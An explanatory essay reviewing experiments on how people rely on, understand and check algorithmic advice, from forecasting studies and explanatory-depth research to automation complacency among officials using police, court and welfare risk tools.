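People may rely on an algorithm less once they see how simple it is. In an experiment at the University of Cologne, participants gave a forecast less weight when they were told that it was an average of ten numbers than when they were told nothing about how the algorithm worked. This seems to conflict with the Swiss interviews, in which officials were comfortable with tools they found easy to follow. The Cologne participants were not police or court staff, and they forecast sales rather than violence. But unlike an interviewer, the researchers could change the description of the algorithm while keeping its advice the same.

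### An average or a neural network

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked 509 online participants to forecast demand for ten products. For each product, participants estimated the next period's demand from a chart of the last ten periods, then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. More accurate final forecasts earned them more money.

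All participants saw the same forecasts, but the researchers randomly gave each of them one of three descriptions of the algorithm. The first group learned only that an algorithm had calculated the forecasts. The second learned that the algorithm averaged demand over the last ten periods, and saw the formula with an example. The third read about a neural network, a machine-learning program that passes numbers through layers of weighted sums, and received all the calculations needed to reproduce a forecast. Both methods could give the same forecasts because demand varied randomly around a constant level. The average is the best forecast for such data, so a well-trained network gives much the same answer.

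| | No explanation | Average of ten numbers | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Expected value of the advice (1 to 7) | 5.57 | 4.90 | 5.47 |
| Average error of final forecasts (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

Suppose a participant first estimates 800 units and the algorithm forecasts 600. At these average weights, the final forecast would be about 701 for someone given no explanation, 727 for someone who knows that the algorithm takes an average, and 689 for someone who has read about the neural network.

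The group that felt it understood the algorithm best used it least. In the journal version of the study, *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) trace much of the difference to people who disregarded the advice completely. Participants did this in 42% of decisions when they knew the advice was an average, compared with 23% when they had no explanation.

All three groups would have done better to copy the algorithm's forecasts, which were off by 66 units on average. Participants who knew about the average made errors 21% larger than those who knew nothing about the method.

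Participants in Cologne also expected less from the advice, so their stated trust and reliance fell together. Some of the American legal professionals, by contrast, made comments that did not match how they used the algorithm. Even in Cologne, lower expectations statistically accounted for less than half of the drop in reliance.

Participants rated their own understanding. They were probably right that they understood the average, which most people learn to calculate at school. Their rating for the neural network is harder to interpret because nobody tested what they had understood. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) also found, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm.

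People may also want an explanation but rely on the advice less after getting one. Haubitz and colleagues surveyed 450 management students, and 94.9% wanted to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. In the same class, 541 students chose which bicycle parts to stock within a weight limit. A simple algorithm that ranked parts by usefulness relative to weight recommended the best possible selection. Students who got no explanation adopted the whole selection about 77% of the time, compared with about 69% for those who got one.

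*Keep It Mystic?* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in an earlier forecasting experiment by the same research group. The effect has therefore appeared in more than one experiment, though all of them involved a simple algorithm that gave excellent advice.

### When a method seems too simple

Haubitz and colleagues also asked participants who had received an explanation to rate the algorithm's complexity for the task from 1 (much too simple) to 7 (much too complex), with 4 meaning about right. The algorithm that averaged ten numbers scored 3.02, and the neural network scored 4.55.

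Reliance rose with these ratings, but only up to the middle of the scale. From 1 to 4, each one-point increase in the rating was associated with a weight of advice about 15 percentage points higher. Above 4, reliance barely changed, so people who found the algorithm far too complex relied on it about as much as those who found it appropriate. Lehmann and colleagues call this pattern a "plateau curve".

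If the researchers are right, people object to a simple method only when it seems too simple for the job. A second experiment in the journal article tested this. The researchers told participants at the start that demand for each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level, which makes an average an obviously sensible forecast. They also replaced the neural network with a regression that checked for a trend.

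In the second experiment, the three groups gave the advice similar weight. Their errors were also similar, at 118 units for those given no explanation and 121 for those who knew about the average. This substantially qualifies the original result, which had suggested that managers should be careful about revealing simple algorithms. Revealing one seems to lower reliance mainly when people do not see why a simple method suits the task. Participants who still found the average too simple continued to discount it.

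The evidence for the plateau curve is weaker than the evidence from the group comparison. The researchers could randomly assign explanations but not opinions about whether an algorithm was too simple, which they asked for after the final forecasts. Some participants may have ignored the advice for another reason and then justified this by calling the algorithm too simple.

Participants in the second experiment rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.05, compared with 3.65 in the first, although they had learned something only about the products and had been given no explanation of the algorithm. Some may have correctly guessed that it took an average. Others may have felt that they understood the algorithm because they understood the task. An officer with long experience of domestic abuse cases could easily feel the same about a form that asks about familiar things.

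In a newer experiment, Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings*, asked people to predict sales with advice from a product manager and from a data scientist who used an algorithm. People relied on the algorithm more when they were told how it worked, but beyond a certain point more detail did not increase their reliance. This result and the apparently contradictory Cologne result both fit the plateau curve if participants thought the data scientist's forecasting algorithm was less crude than an average of ten numbers, as they presumably did.

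### Visible rules in immigration cases

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, used a task much closer to official work. Participants read the relevant law, then granted or refused 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit in the Netherlands. They worked without support, with if-then rules or with machine learning. The rules produced a suggestion, and participants could look up the rules and the data behind it. The machine-learning system gave a suggestion and an estimate of its certainty, but no reasons. Half of each system's suggestions were wrong.

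| Average number correct out of 30 | No support | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inexperienced" participants | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
| "Experienced" participants | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| All participants | 23.2 | 24.65 | 25.8 |

Most participants were master's students on programmes that prepare people to work in government. "Experienced" participants had applied for a visa or residence permit, mostly as international students. This experience is useful, but it is an applicant's rather than a decision-maker's. The researchers could not recruit enough decision-makers from the Dutch immigration service. They included a few civil servants from another large agency and saw no reason to think the civil servants' results differed, though there were too few of them to test this statistically.

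Janssen and colleagues conclude that people caught more mistakes when they could see the rules. This is plausible, but the number of correct decisions does not directly measure how many mistakes people caught. A participant who got 26 cases right might have accepted all 15 correct suggestions and caught 11 of the 15 wrong ones. Another with the same score might have caught 13 wrong suggestions but rejected two correct ones.

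It is also odd that such poor tools helped at all. Someone who followed every suggestion would have got 15 cases right, far fewer than participants managed on their own, so the benefit must have come from something other than reliable suggestions. Perhaps an unexpected suggestion made participants look at the case again. The visible rules also restated much of the law that participants were supposed to apply, so participants could refer to them even when the suggestion was wrong.

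An immigration official who reads a rule can check it against the law, and the researchers had chosen only cases with an undisputed answer. A points table for violence would be less useful to read, because a police officer has no statute for checking whether a weapon threat should be worth 3 points or 5.

The two tools also made mistakes for different reasons. The rules failed partly because they left out certain exceptions, while the machine-learning system had learned from skewed data. Errors caused by missing exceptions may be easier to spot. The gap between the tools was only 1.15 cases out of 30, roughly twice what chance would typically produce. The experiment is worth repeating with officials, but its result is weak evidence for a general rule.

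Even with the rules in view, participants still decided about four cases in 30 wrongly, and the "experienced" ones missed errors too.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

The most informative experiments on catching errors involved apartment prices in New York. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 members of the public for four experiments. Most participants estimated prices with help from a linear model, which is a weighted sum, like many risk tools.

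Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and only some participants saw its weights. Every version made the same predictions for typical apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. This is a test of actual understanding, unlike the self-ratings in Cologne. People who could see the two-fact model's weights did best, as one would expect. But those who could see all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights at all. An official might similarly struggle to predict a result from a long table of differently weighted items. (ODARA should be easier, since every "yes" counts for one point.)

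Although participants understood the small visible model better, on typical apartments they followed it no more closely than the large hidden one. Following either model exactly would have made them more accurate. They rated their confidence in the small visible model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this did not affect their estimates. In the second experiment, which used lower prices, the difference in confidence disappeared.

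The researchers then included an apartment that the model badly overpriced. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the weights could have helped them notice the problem. The second experiment gave the same result.

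The number of facts the model used made no clear difference to how well people caught its errors. Even with a two-fact model, which is about as simple as a useful model can be, people corrected its mistake less when they could see the weights than when they could not.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew they would receive a model's advice, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, where participants saw the model's prediction first, but it was not detectable when they received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

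Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights caused information overload, so people overlooked what was strange about the apartment. "Overload" seems a strong word for a model with two weights. Perhaps people who see a formula concentrate on the factors it includes and neglect everything else. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, but both suggest that an officer who can see the points might pay too much attention to the total and too little to the rest of the case.

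The visible weights were very useful to the researchers, however. They invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see that the model gave too much weight to bathrooms. Someone reviewing the five-question domestic abuse form could likewise see from the points table that a weapon threat alone gives green, and then change the points or add a warning for such cases. An officer looking at the same table during a night shift might notice only that the form had counted the weapon and given it 3 points.

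These participants were laypeople, and the researchers tested one kind of model in one setting. The mistake also came from the model's weights. In the invented case, the victim mentioned a knife but the form recorded no weapon, and an officer couldn't discover that error by reading the points table.

### Relying less is not the same as checking better

The Cologne experiment contained only good advice, and the participants who discounted the average made worse forecasts. Their behaviour does not show how they would have handled a real error. To measure whether people check advice, researchers have to include both correct and incorrect advice and see whether they treat the two differently.

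*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people used advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, an explanation, or both. Participants who saw only the overall advice followed it when it was correct or overrode it when it was wrong 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who saw both additions.

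People could have achieved that result without better judgment, simply by following the system more often. If they had followed a random 74% of its advice, they would have followed 74% of the correct advice and overridden 26% of the wrong advice, which gives (0.75 × 74%) + (0.25 × 26%) = 62%. Following a random 84% would have given 67%. Following all of it would have given 75%, which is higher than the average in every group.

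The researchers concluded that the groups differed in how often they followed the advice, but not in how well they told good advice from bad. When participants overrode the system, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Random overrides of this system would have introduced three errors for every one they corrected, so participants had at best a modest ability to pick out its mistakes.

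Officials who start overriding a risk tool after seeing how it assigns points could do similar harm, unless the tool is wrong more often than right.

### Why the Swiss officials were not put off

The Cologne participants saw the calculation, while many Swiss officials saw mainly a questionnaire. Someone who has filled in DyRiAS's 39 plain questions may find the tool easy to use but have no reason to think its method crude, since a long list of sensible questions looks thorough. This person's knowledge of the calculation is closer to that of the Cologne group that received no explanation than to that of the group that knew about the average.

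The officials also had tools chosen by a police force or prison authority, and many interviewees trusted the people who had built those tools, whereas the online participants had only a short description from researchers they did not know. None of these experiments varied whether an employer had approved the algorithm, so the effect of approval on trust remains a guess.

Officials' power to override an algorithm may have mattered more than its simplicity. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 280 people forecast bicycle rentals, and some had to decide beforehand whether to use a model. Of those who saw graphs of how the model worked, 63.9% chose to use it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Permission to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles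 had a much larger effect: 73.9% of those who had it chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept the forecasts unchanged.

Bohlen and colleagues set out to replicate earlier work on adjustable forecasts, not the Cologne or apartment experiments. Their study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the graphs. People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, but the researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to test an effect of that size properly. Still, the result fits the Swiss interviews, since officials who could override the tool may have felt little need to know how it worked out its answers.

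Ease of use is also a poor guide to whether officials could predict a tool's results. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that people can anticipate what even a highly complex algorithm will do if it matches concepts they already understand. An experienced officer might therefore predict DyRiAS's results fairly well if its interacting rules reflected how experienced officers think. A much simpler form can still surprise officers if its points do not match their sense of what is dangerous.

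If the Cologne results carry over to police work, showing officers the points could make some of them rely on a form less. Many people think violence is complicated, so a sum of five numbers may seem inadequate for predicting it. The second Cologne experiment suggests that a force could avoid this by also explaining why a simple sum is good enough. An officer who knew that weighting VioGén's risk factors had barely improved on counting them would have less reason to dismiss a short checklist as crude, though they would still need to notice when someone had filled it in wrongly.

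## Experiments on the feeling of understanding

Many people believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is a form of the illusion of understanding, the belief that you can explain how something works when you can't. If officials have the same illusion about a risk tool, they could honestly call it easy to follow without being able to say how it scores a case.

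### Zips and can openers

The standard experiment comes from Rozenblit and Keil's *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes its steps. Participants learned a 7-point scale through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Then they rated their understanding again.

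According to a later calculation from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, the second ratings were about half a standard deviation lower than the first. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average second rating would have been lower than about 69% of the first ratings. In a newer version with 69 students and 12 household devices, average ratings fell from 4.12 to 3.40 out of 7 (Wilson and Marsh, 2024, *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*).

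Rozenblit and Keil found a smaller illusion, or none, for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. People can usually tell whether they know the capital of a country. It is less obvious what a complete explanation of a mechanism would include, so gaps are easier to overlook.

The drop in ratings only partly reflects ignorance about the thing explained. Wilson and Marsh's students explained six of the 12 devices, and their ratings fell more for the six they hadn't explained than for the six they had. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that trying to explain a zip made people report knowing less about how snow forms. People may also give lower ratings the second time because they are rating again. To check this, Meyers and colleagues added a control group that explained nothing. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence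 of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, ratings in that group fell too, though by less. So explaining seems to make people more modest about what they know, but part of the drop would have happened anyway.

### A judge and an algorithm

People seem to overestimate their understanding of human decisions even more than their understanding of algorithms. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked 400 Americans recruited online how well they understood the way a prisoner's risk of reoffending is assessed before parole. For half of them, the assessor was a judge on a parole board, and for the other half it was COMPAS, the risk tool with 137 questions. Some rated their understanding straight away. Others first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

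| Average felt understanding (1 to 7) | Judge | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Rated before explaining | 5.35 | 3.96 |
| Rated after explaining | 3.22 | 3.03 |

Each person gave only one rating, so the lower figures can't come from people rating themselves more modestly the second time. Explaining removed most of the judge's advantage over COMPAS. Respondents had learned almost nothing about either assessor, yet those who rated COMPAS straight away put their understanding near the middle of the scale.

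Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision and assume that another person makes it the same way. In a further experiment, they told some respondents that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and others that people find it very difficult. After trying to explain the judge's process, those told it was easy lowered their rating of how well they understood it by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 points for those told it was difficult. For the algorithm, the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups.

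The pattern appears in medicine as well as criminal justice. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 participants, who believed they understood medical decisions better when a human made them than when an algorithm did.

These results complicate the Swiss officials' preference for gut feeling over a surprising score. Officials might find it as hard to explain how they or a colleague reached a view as to explain how the tool works, even though they may think they understand the judgement well and the tool only partly. The experiments did not test whether people overestimate their insight into their own decisions, so extending the results to officials' own judgement is a guess.

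### Explanations, read and unread

An explanation can give people a false sense of understanding even if they don't read it. According to Ostinelli and colleagues, knowing that they could look something up makes people feel empowered and more in control, and they mistake this feeling for understanding. This can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The effect also depends on whether people expect the explanation to help them use the algorithm more effectively.

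When a tool's scoring rules are published, as when a court puts the PSA's points on its website, others can check them, but publication may also reassure staff who never read them. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI may strengthen people's mistaken beliefs about what they know, because they may feel they already know whatever they could easily ask it.

Other people's knowledge can have a similar effect. Wilson describes research in which people rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena higher after reading that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easily accessible. Swiss officials who trusted the makers of their tools knew that somebody understood the scoring, and some may have felt that they understood it too.

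Reading an explanation does not necessarily remove the illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's method to an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. The system used seven facts about each borrower and combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so nobody could follow its calculation directly. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which red and blue shading showed how far each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They could also look at more requests and try out invented ones.

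The researchers guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it alone online. After studying the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the system made its predictions and answered eight test questions. In six they predicted the system's result for a borrower, and in two they chose which of three borrowers it would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Finally, they saw how many answers they had got right.

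| Average felt understanding (1 to 7) | Video call | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | not asked | 4.33 |
| After studying the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated themselves lower at the end than they had before seeing any explanation. Writing an account barely changed their ratings, perhaps because they put less effort into it than people with a researcher watching. Seeing their results lowered their ratings. Repeated self-rating alone is unlikely to explain this drop, because their ratings had hardly moved over the previous two steps.

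The participants had some reason to be disappointed, since the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers out of eight and the video group 2.85, when guessing would have given 1.86. They had still learned something, because their wrong answers were often close. Chromik and colleagues measured how many risk bands separated each answer from the correct one, and the average was a little over 1, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

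A low self-rating can also be a sign of learning. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same rating before and after seeing explanations of an AI system, yet told the researchers that their understanding had improved. According to the researchers, the explanations filled some gaps but also showed participants how much more there was to know. If a police force trained officers in scoring and then asked how well they understood the form, their ratings might therefore stay the same or even fall, although they had learned a good deal.

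### Familiar questions

An officer who has filled in the same form for years may mistake familiarity with its questions for an understanding of how it is scored. This is an inference, because the people in these experiments were not officials rating the tools they used at work, but there are several reasons to think it likely.

Chromik and colleagues note that people who can name the main parts of a system often assume that they know how all of it works. The visible parts of a questionnaire are its questions, so an officer who can list all five on the domestic abuse form may not notice that the list leaves out the points and cut-offs. The questions also resemble what an experienced officer would ask anyway, so the officer could be tempted to assume that the form weighs the answers the same way they would. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people project their own reasoning less onto algorithms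 than onto other people, but the algorithm in their study had no familiar questions.

Expertise may not stop officers from overestimating their understanding either. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. Officers presumably see domestic violence as part of their field, and could extend that confidence to a form about it.

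Some officials who say they understand a tool may mean that they know how to use it, in which case they are under no illusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker. The person wants to know what to press, not how radio waves carry sound. Swiss officials who called their tools easy to follow may have meant it in this practical sense.

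Another reason to expect a weaker illusion of understanding with the simplest tools is that people overestimate their knowledge of procedures and facts much less than their knowledge of mechanisms. Adding up points is a procedure, and how many points each answer gets is a fact. An officer who has never seen the points probably realizes they don't know them. The illusion should be stronger for a tool such as DyRiAS, whose rules interact, than for ODARA's simple count.

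### How to test officials on their own tool

The Pennsylvania interviews came close to such a test because they revealed judges' misconceptions about their sentencing tool. Measuring an illusion of understanding would also require knowing how well the judges thought they understood the tool.

With the five-question form, officers could begin the test by rating their understanding from 1 to 7. Each rating needs a clear description, or officers will rate different things. On Chromik and colleagues' scale, a 1 meant being able to name the facts the system used and what it predicted, and a 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others. By that standard, an officer who knew all five questions by heart but nothing about their weights should answer 1. For this form, a 7 could mean being able to work out the colour for any set of answers.

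Officers would then write down how the form turns answers into a colour, marking any gaps, and predict the colour for 12 sample cases without seeing the form. Before starting, they would also say how many they expected to get right. An officer who expects 11 and gets 6 has overestimated by five, but a rating of 5 out of 7 can't be checked this way because nobody knows what score out of 12 it corresponds to.

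An officer who knows none of the points could simply count the "yes" answers and choose green for none or one, amber for two or three, and red for four or five. This rule gives the correct colour for 28 of the 32 possible sets of answers. A test with randomly chosen cases would therefore make the officer look like an expert, so it should include cases where counting fails.

| Questions answered "yes" | Colour from counting | Actual colour |
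|---|---|---|
| Weapon threat | green | green (3 points) |
| Recent separation, substance misuse | amber | green (3 points) |
| Weapon threat, earlier assault | amber | amber (6 points) |
| Weapon threat, earlier assault, recent separation | amber | red (8 points) |

The next question would be which single answer could change the colour. In the original case, missing the weapon turned amber into green, but changing either of the other two "yes" answers to "no" would have left the form amber. An officer who knows this knows to confirm the weapon answer with the victim before leaving.

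Those questions cover only the scoring rule. A fuller test would also cover what counts as a "yes", where the points came from, and how many people in the green band went on to hurt someone. Participants should also be allowed to answer "I can't tell". Someone who rates their understanding of a complicated tool at 2 and then declines to predict its score isn't overestimating their understanding, and may be more careful than a colleague who guesses well.

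Officers would rate their understanding again after seeing their test results. Half the officers should do an unrelated task instead of the test, so that the researchers can subtract any drop caused by rating twice. Gaviria and Corredor calculate that detecting an effect as large as Rozenblit and Keil's takes about 64 people per group, so this experiment would need about 128 officers. That is four times as many people as the St. Gallen researchers interviewed, but a large police force could run the experiment during a morning's training.

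Officers could do well on the test and still miss errors. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a simple model's weights helped people predict its results but did not help them correct its large mistakes. The test would therefore need some cases with a wrong answer already on the form, such as a knife that appears in the officer's notes but not in the ticked boxes.

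Taking the test once would not necessarily cure overconfidence either. When Wilson had participants repeat the rating and explanation tasks a week later, their ratings fell again, by more than the first time.

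## Automation complacency: the theory and its tests in public administration

The theory of automation complacency attributes missed errors mainly to where people direct their attention, and much less to how well they understand a system. It began in aviation, with worries about pilots who had stopped monitoring the cockpit automation. The few tests in public administration have mostly found that people don't defer to algorithms more than to human advisers, but researchers have seldom recreated the conditions in which complacency should appear.

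### Attention and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Attention is limited, so someone who supervises a machine while doing other work has to neglect something, and a machine that has been working well looks like the safest thing to neglect. The review found complacency in both experts and beginners when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Practice alone did not get rid of it.

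Checking less can also be reasonable. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), a report on a route-planning experiment, cites an argument by Moray that moving attention away from an automated task can be a good strategy. An officer who rereads every answer on a form that has never caused trouble takes that time from other work, perhaps a call to the victim.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a classic experiment in which 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program checked for malfunctions. The program missed some, and the researchers measured how many of these the participants noticed. For some participants, the program caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low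 and high every 10 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose program kept changing. People noticed failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the program was.

This experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and for some participants the program was constantly poor. People apparently relaxed because its performance stayed constant, which the theory's usual summary, that people check reliable systems less, leaves out. This matters for risk tools, which are far from perfect but rarely surprise their users. An officer could use an inaccurate form for years and see no change in how well it works, because if a woman with a green result is attacked eight months later, a different officer may take the call.

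### What a measure of complacency needs

Measuring complacency requires a record of what people checked and a standard for what they should have checked. The five-question domestic abuse form can supply both. In the case with the missed knife, the officer ticked "yes" for recent separation and substance misuse, which gave 3 points and a green result. Changing either answer to "no" would leave the form green, but changing any of the three "no" answers (weapon, earlier assault, breach of a court order) to "yes" would turn it amber. So an officer with time to check only three answers should check the "no" answers.

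Suppose an officer instead rereads the notes on the separation, the substance misuse and the court order. They have checked 60% of the form but only a third of the answers that could change the result, and have missed the knife. The software could record which notes officers read if they had to click on an answer to see the notes behind it. Researchers could also track officers' eye movements.

Agreement rates, such as the 95% figure from Spain, don't show what officers inspected. Counting how often people follow wrong results is a better measure, but it still doesn't separate those who never looked from those who looked and misjudged what they saw.

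Asking people how much they check or trust a system may be worse than either. In the route-planning experiment, 90 people compared their original route on a map with a detour that an AI system supposedly recommended. The detour was better in 15 of the 19 rounds. In the other four, the map showed that the disruption wasn't on the original route, so anyone who looked closely could see that the recommendation was wrong.

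Participants followed 46% of the wrong recommendations, yet 88% said afterwards that they had not trusted the AI blindly. A questionnaire measured their tendency to hand work over to AI and their tendency to neglect monitoring it, but neither correlated with how often they followed wrong recommendations.

About half of the participants also received a short explanation, such as that there had been an accident and the detour would avoid the traffic jam. On the questionnaire, they scored slightly lower for complacency than the others (3.17 against 3.46 out of 5). Anyone relying on the questionnaire alone would have recommended the explanations, but participants who received them typically followed two of the four wrong recommendations, compared with one of four among those who did not.

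Participants also rejected about a fifth of the correct recommendations. Overall, their decisions work out at 14.2 good choices in 19 rounds, fewer than the 15 they would have made by accepting every recommendation.

### The control problem

Philosophers and lawyers have concluded more broadly from this kind of research that people become worse at controlling a system as it becomes more dependable. Zerilli's slides for a conference talk, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), describe how an operator starts to assume the system is infallible and stops actively monitoring it, and so detects fewer of its failures.

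This could matter to a police force that is improving its risk form. Suppose officers catch half of the form's errors when errors are common, but only one in twenty once they become rarer.

| Wrong results in 1,000 cases | Share that officers catch | Wrong results that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 5% | 95 |
| 20 | 5% | 19 |

Halving the form's errors from 200 to 100 barely helps, because officers stop catching the ones that remain. Only a much better form makes a large difference. On this view, authorities should generally keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task, because human supervisors can't be relied on to catch their errors.

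The numbers depend on how sharply checking declines. If officers still caught 30% of errors after the first improvement, 70 errors would remain and the improvement would clearly have been worthwhile. The argument also may not apply to simple risk tools, since ODARA's accuracy of 0.58 to 0.77 is far below an autopilot's. It probably applies only if officers treat a form as dependable because they never hear about its failures, in which case they could become complacent about a tool that isn't dependable.

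### Dutch school boards and civil servants

The largest direct tests in public administration found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance.

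The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to follow the score and dismiss that teacher or believe the written evaluations instead. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants |
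|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Members of the public were a reasonable choice for this task because Dutch school boards include lay volunteers. The civil servants worked in many fields, and the survey went to police staff, ministries and municipalities. Together, the first two studies were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points between the algorithm and the consultants.

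This is good evidence that people don't automatically believe a number produced by a computer, but weaker evidence about complacency. Participants made one decision with nothing else to do, and had no past experience of the scores working well. The evidence against the score was in the same table, so checking it took no effort. A closer test of complacency would keep participants busy, put the conflicting evidence in a separate file, and record who opened it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that deference could become more common as officials gain experience with algorithms that perform well.

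The participants who ignored the score were also not obviously right to do so. If they believed it was 95% accurate, they had a strong reason to follow it. Overriding it about nine times in ten shows independence, but the experiment had no correct answer to show whether this was good judgement.

### Selective adherence and the benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, which here meant following a low score more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. In the March 2020 study, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among 792 respondents of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% did so when she had a Dutch one.

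That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts effects only in the predicted direction. Most of it came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, 6.2% dismissed the teacher when the name was Dutch and 12.9% when it was Moroccan. In the algorithm group, the figures were 10.6% and 11.6%. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that algorithms reduce discrimination. But a rise of one percentage point in the algorithm group is weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively in this way.

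Among the civil servants the pattern reversed, and 5.0% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name compared with 8.3% for a Dutch name. The survey began on 2 February 2021, after the Dutch government had resigned in mid-January over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to pick out benefit applications for closer checks, with nationality as one of its criteria. They wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded back as much as tens of thousands of euros.

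A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the survey asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the rates of following the algorithm (6.9%) and the consultants (8.8%) did not differ significantly. This fits the researchers' explanation that the scandal had made civil servants more alert. But the researchers acknowledge that people answering a survey through a government-linked panel may also want to look unprejudiced. A survey of the same officials before the scandal would have helped to separate the two explanations, but nobody had done one.

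In the scandal, tax staff checked the flagged applications by hand, but their review failed to stop a biased tool. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. An official who shares the tool's bias can check a case at length and still find nothing wrong with the result.

Dutch police officers also preferred advice that fitted their expectations, but their expectations about escape routes presumably came from experience rather than from stereotypes about a group. Evidence from real courts more closely resembles the teacher experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's study of Kentucky, which made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low risk score for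 a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less complacent than the theory might suggest. They answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

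This evidence is valuable because the errors were real and the workers did not know that anyone would study how they handled them. The workers had also spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, and forming their own view of the case was part of their job. A police supervisor who receives only a colour has much less to compare it with.

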